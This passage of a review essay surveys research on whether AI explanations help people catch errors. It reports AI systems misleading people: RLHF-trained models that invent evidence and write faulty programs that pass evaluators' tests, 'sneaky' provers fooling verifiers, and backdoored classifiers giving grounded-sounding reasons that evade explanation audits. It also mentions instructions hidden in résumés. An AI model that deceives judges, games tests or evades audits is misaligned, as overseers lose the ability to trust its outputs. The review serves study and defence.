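| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but the table only partly supports this. People who read a trace accepted many more right answers but no more wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument led people to accept more wrong answers. Arguments on both sides reduced over-reliance the most, but each row is based on only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so even a difference of seven points could be due to chance.

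People also rated whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They rated 83% of the one-sided arguments helpful, the highest share, although another model had written them after R1 answered. R1's own traces did worst, at 56.5%. People accepted 87% of the answers whose traces they found helpful and judged 56% of those answers correctly, compared with 36% accepted and 67% judged correctly when they found the trace unhelpful. Most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so a confusing trace may have been a useful warning.

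Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, ran a larger experiment with 320 people and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants read a few facts about a student or an adult, then decided whether the student had passed a class or whether the adult earned more than a certain amount. GPT-4o supplied a prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

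The explanations did not significantly change how often people decided correctly. People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation, and reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. The effect tapered off with the most persuasive explanations, perhaps because readers found the exaggerated language unconvincing. The researchers had expected these explanations to increase reliance the most. They also slowed people down, and the measured delay leaves out some of the reading time because the clock started only when the whole explanation was on the screen.

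Explanations can also help people catch AI errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. When people saw only the AI's answer, they agreed with 62.5% of its correct answers and corrected 27.5% of its wrong ones. With a language model's explanation, they agreed with 89.2% of the correct answers and corrected 47.5% of the wrong ones, which is still less than half. Experts' explanations helped less, raising the figures to 68.3% and 36.2%.

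A likely reason for the different results is that readers could check some explanations and not others. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of an explanation with the question. But a reader can't tell for certain whether a student passed from an argument about the student's study habits.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) supports this interpretation. Participants checked answers that an AI system had produced from a document. They used either the full document, passages that a search tool had picked out, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. They worked faster with the passages than with the full document, and about as accurately. They were also fast with the explanations, but they relied on the AI too much and made more mistakes. Long answers may have made this worse.

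Earlier studies found similar problems. According to Palod and colleagues, Gagan Bansal and others reported in 2021 that explanations made people agree with an AI system more often, whether or not it was right. In 2024, Manasi Sharma and others found that users who saw one response at a time trusted unfaithful explanations as much as genuine ones. In 2025, Sunnie Kim and others found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. But few people open the sources, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

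### Training solutions that a weaker model can check

If people benefit mainly from explanations they can check, developers can try to train models to write such explanations. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). They call a solution legible if a reader can understand it well enough to spot any errors.

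Ordinary training can make a model's solutions harder for people to follow. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers to grade-school maths problems. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. Contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate as training went on.

The researchers' alternative works in rounds:

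1. The prover writes solutions to problems with known answers.
2. The verifier trains on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, and learns to give the right ones higher scores.
3. The prover trains in two roles. In the helpful role, it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it should write incorrect ones that do so.
4. The new solutions join the verifier's training data. Both models return to their original weights, and the next round begins.

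Let v be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. If v is above zero, the prover's reward is v when the solution suits its role (correct for the helpful role, wrong for the sneaky one) and −v when it doesn't. If v is zero or below, the reward is −1. For example, a wrong solution with v = 0.5 gives a reward of 0.5 in the sneaky role and −0.5 in the helpful one.

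Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became more accurate. The contractors also judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately as training went on, although the reward depended on the small model's scores and the known answers, not on human ratings. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those from before training, and many more were correct. But the prover solved fewer problems than one trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax.

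Sneaky solutions also became harder for people to judge, but this comes from a pilot study that the researchers think may be flawed. The method worked when the verifier was trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computing power used to train the prover. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, possibly because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself.

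The method requires problems with known answers, and Kirchner and colleagues tested it only on simple maths. They also distinguish legibility from explaining how the model reasoned. A legible solution lets a reader check that the answer is right, even if the prover found it another way. Legibility would be enough for the Sudoku puzzle in the first section, where the full grid proves that the cells are correct. It would not reveal whether an essay was plagiarised, because a copied essay can also be clear.

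One proposal is to let one model solve the problem by any method and train another to rewrite the solution as a readable proof. This might avoid the legibility tax, the accuracy lost when a model is trained to write readable solutions, but the proof would reflect the original reasoning even less closely.

Another approach is to give the judge opposing arguments, as in Palod and colleagues' experiment. Kirchner and colleagues cite mixed results from earlier debates between people. Alicia Parrish and others found in 2022 that debate did not help judges who had little time. Julian Michael and others found in 2023 that judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

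### Training on approval

Kirchner and colleagues rewarded their prover, in its helpful role, for being convincing only if its answer was correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with rewards that imitate human approval and do not depend on whether the whole answer is right. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, and its reward depended only on the two simplest tests because people in a pilot study had usually used a few simple tests to judge programs.

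The researchers then had people judge outputs from before and after this training. Thirty-five people had three minutes for each answer about a story, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. When the reward model was trained on people's judgements of such arguments, people accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers about stories, up from 41.0% before training. For wrong programs, the share accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. The trained models made up evidence or cited only evidence that supported their answer, and they wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

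*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, later reported serious problems in the code behind these results. The reward model never received the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model being trained received so little of the story that 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from the text it had. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

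Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two reward models used with the stories. They gave both models the full story and switched to a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, but there was still no reward hacking. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model.

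The original experiment therefore gives little evidence about how often normal training makes models misleading. It does show that when neither a model nor its judge has the facts, the model may learn to earn more reward by sounding right. The people in the study had the story, but the resulting arguments still fooled them when they had only three minutes.

Chandna and colleagues accept the general point that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides further evidence. After training on human feedback, more than 80% of a model's responses received the highest rating, an increase of 48%. Misleading language also became more common. On political questions, vague "weasel words" increased by about 9.8% and unverified claims by 4.2%. These figures measure the model's language, not how many readers it misled.

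### What developers read when they supervise software agents

People in these experiments judged one answer at a time. Developers who use software agents, which plan and carry out programming tasks with some independence, have much more to check. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they check agents' work. All used agents at least weekly, and 12 worked for Microsoft, as the researchers did.

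Most of the developers never made a point of reading an agent's reasoning trace while it worked, and those who looked usually skimmed it. They put more effort into preparation. They set limits on what the agent could do, agreed a plan with it and divided the work into small pieces that would be easier to test. Afterwards they reviewed the result, often with one of four shortcuts:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
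- They read the test results instead of the code.
- They skimmed summaries, the agent's stated reasons and the names of functions for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when it used a language or library they didn't know.

Each shortcut can miss an error. A plan is a kind of explanation written in advance, and the agent may not follow it. Tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators discovered. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, but similar models can make the same mistake.

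Several developers said the amount of code was a problem in itself. They took longer to understand code they hadn't written, and one spent a long time working out how to change a font size. They also had to review everything again after each correction, because the agent might have changed other parts. If an agent writes 500 lines and revises them three times, a careful reviewer has to read 2,000 lines. One developer read and approved every line of code in a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes.

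The sample is small and consists of experienced users at well-resourced companies. They mostly gave agents small tasks, so ignoring the trace was less risky. Longer tasks would give them more reason to read the trace, which would also be longer.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that heavy use of agents also makes people worse overseers. People who approve one request after another stop paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. They may also lose the skills needed to judge work they no longer do themselves. If developers then train agents on these approvals, the agents learn from poor judgements. Mitchell and colleagues recommend pausing at important decisions, rotating overseers and having them practise to maintain their skills. They present no new experiment, and part of their evidence comes from the interview study above,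 which Passi co-wrote.

### Three checks on an explanation

Automatic checks could reduce how much people have to read by directing them to suspicious cases. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, tested such checks on language models that label a text and give a short reason. They planted a backdoor in each model, so that a hidden trigger in the text would force a label the attacker chose. The auditor could see the text, the label and the explanation, but did not know the trigger and could not look inside the model.

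The simplest check measures how much of the explanation comes from the text. The score is the larger of two numbers: the share of the explanation's main words that appear in the text, and the explanation's similarity to the closest clause in the text. A lower score makes the explanation more suspicious. The threshold, set with 256 clean examples, is meant to flag no more than 5% of harmless texts.

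Before the check, at least 98.7% of attacks succeeded. With it, fewer than 2% succeeded in 37 of the 40 combinations of model, dataset and attack, though half succeeded in the worst combination. The check worked because most backdoors changed the label without producing an explanation that fitted the text.

An attacker can get around this by also training the model to give reasons that sound grounded in the text. On news articles, 69% to 92% of these attacks got past the first check, even with a threshold that flagged 10% of harmless texts. Liu and Zou then also tested whether the evidence supported the label. They gave the model only the words it had quoted, then the article without them, and compared the labels. With these tests added, 46% to 63% of the attacks still got through, which is too many for automatic use.

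They conclude that auditors should ask separately whether an explanation is grounded in the input, whether it supports the decision and whether it caused the decision. Suppose a moderation model labels a threatening post "harmless" because it contains the trigger "blue lantern", and quotes the sentence "Have a nice day" as its reason:

| Check | Question in this example | What the auditor needs |
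|---|---|---|
| Grounded in the input | Does the post contain "Have a nice day"? | The post and the explanation |
| Supports the decision | Is that sentence a good reason to call the post harmless? | The same text, and a judgement about what counts as a good reason |
| Caused the decision | Would the label change without that sentence, or without "blue lantern"? | A way to run the model on edited posts or examine its activations |

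An auditor who has only the text can establish whether the explanation is grounded and form an opinion about whether it supports the decision, but can't tell what caused the decision. Even an auditor who can rerun the model may never think to remove "blue lantern".

### A legal right to an explanation

Most people who lose a job or a loan because of an AI system can't run the model again. Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives some of them a right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and lending, if the decision significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not mention faithfulness or require an account of the model's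 internal computation. But it presumably requires the stated grounds to be accurate, since an explanation that gave the wrong grounds would hardly be meaningful. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the right was due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, so the right's practical effect may depend on the outcome.

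In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four language models on 210 résumés for 14 kinds of job and found that the models' hiring decisions often did not match the reasons they gave. Instructions hidden in a résumé could cause such mismatches even when the final decision stayed the same. Roy and colleagues argue that where the law may entitle applicants to an explanation, compliance depends partly on whether the reported assessments are accurate. Their audit checks whether the decision, the reasons and the résumé are consistent with one another, so an employer could pass it and still give an applicant reasons that had nothing to do with the rejection.
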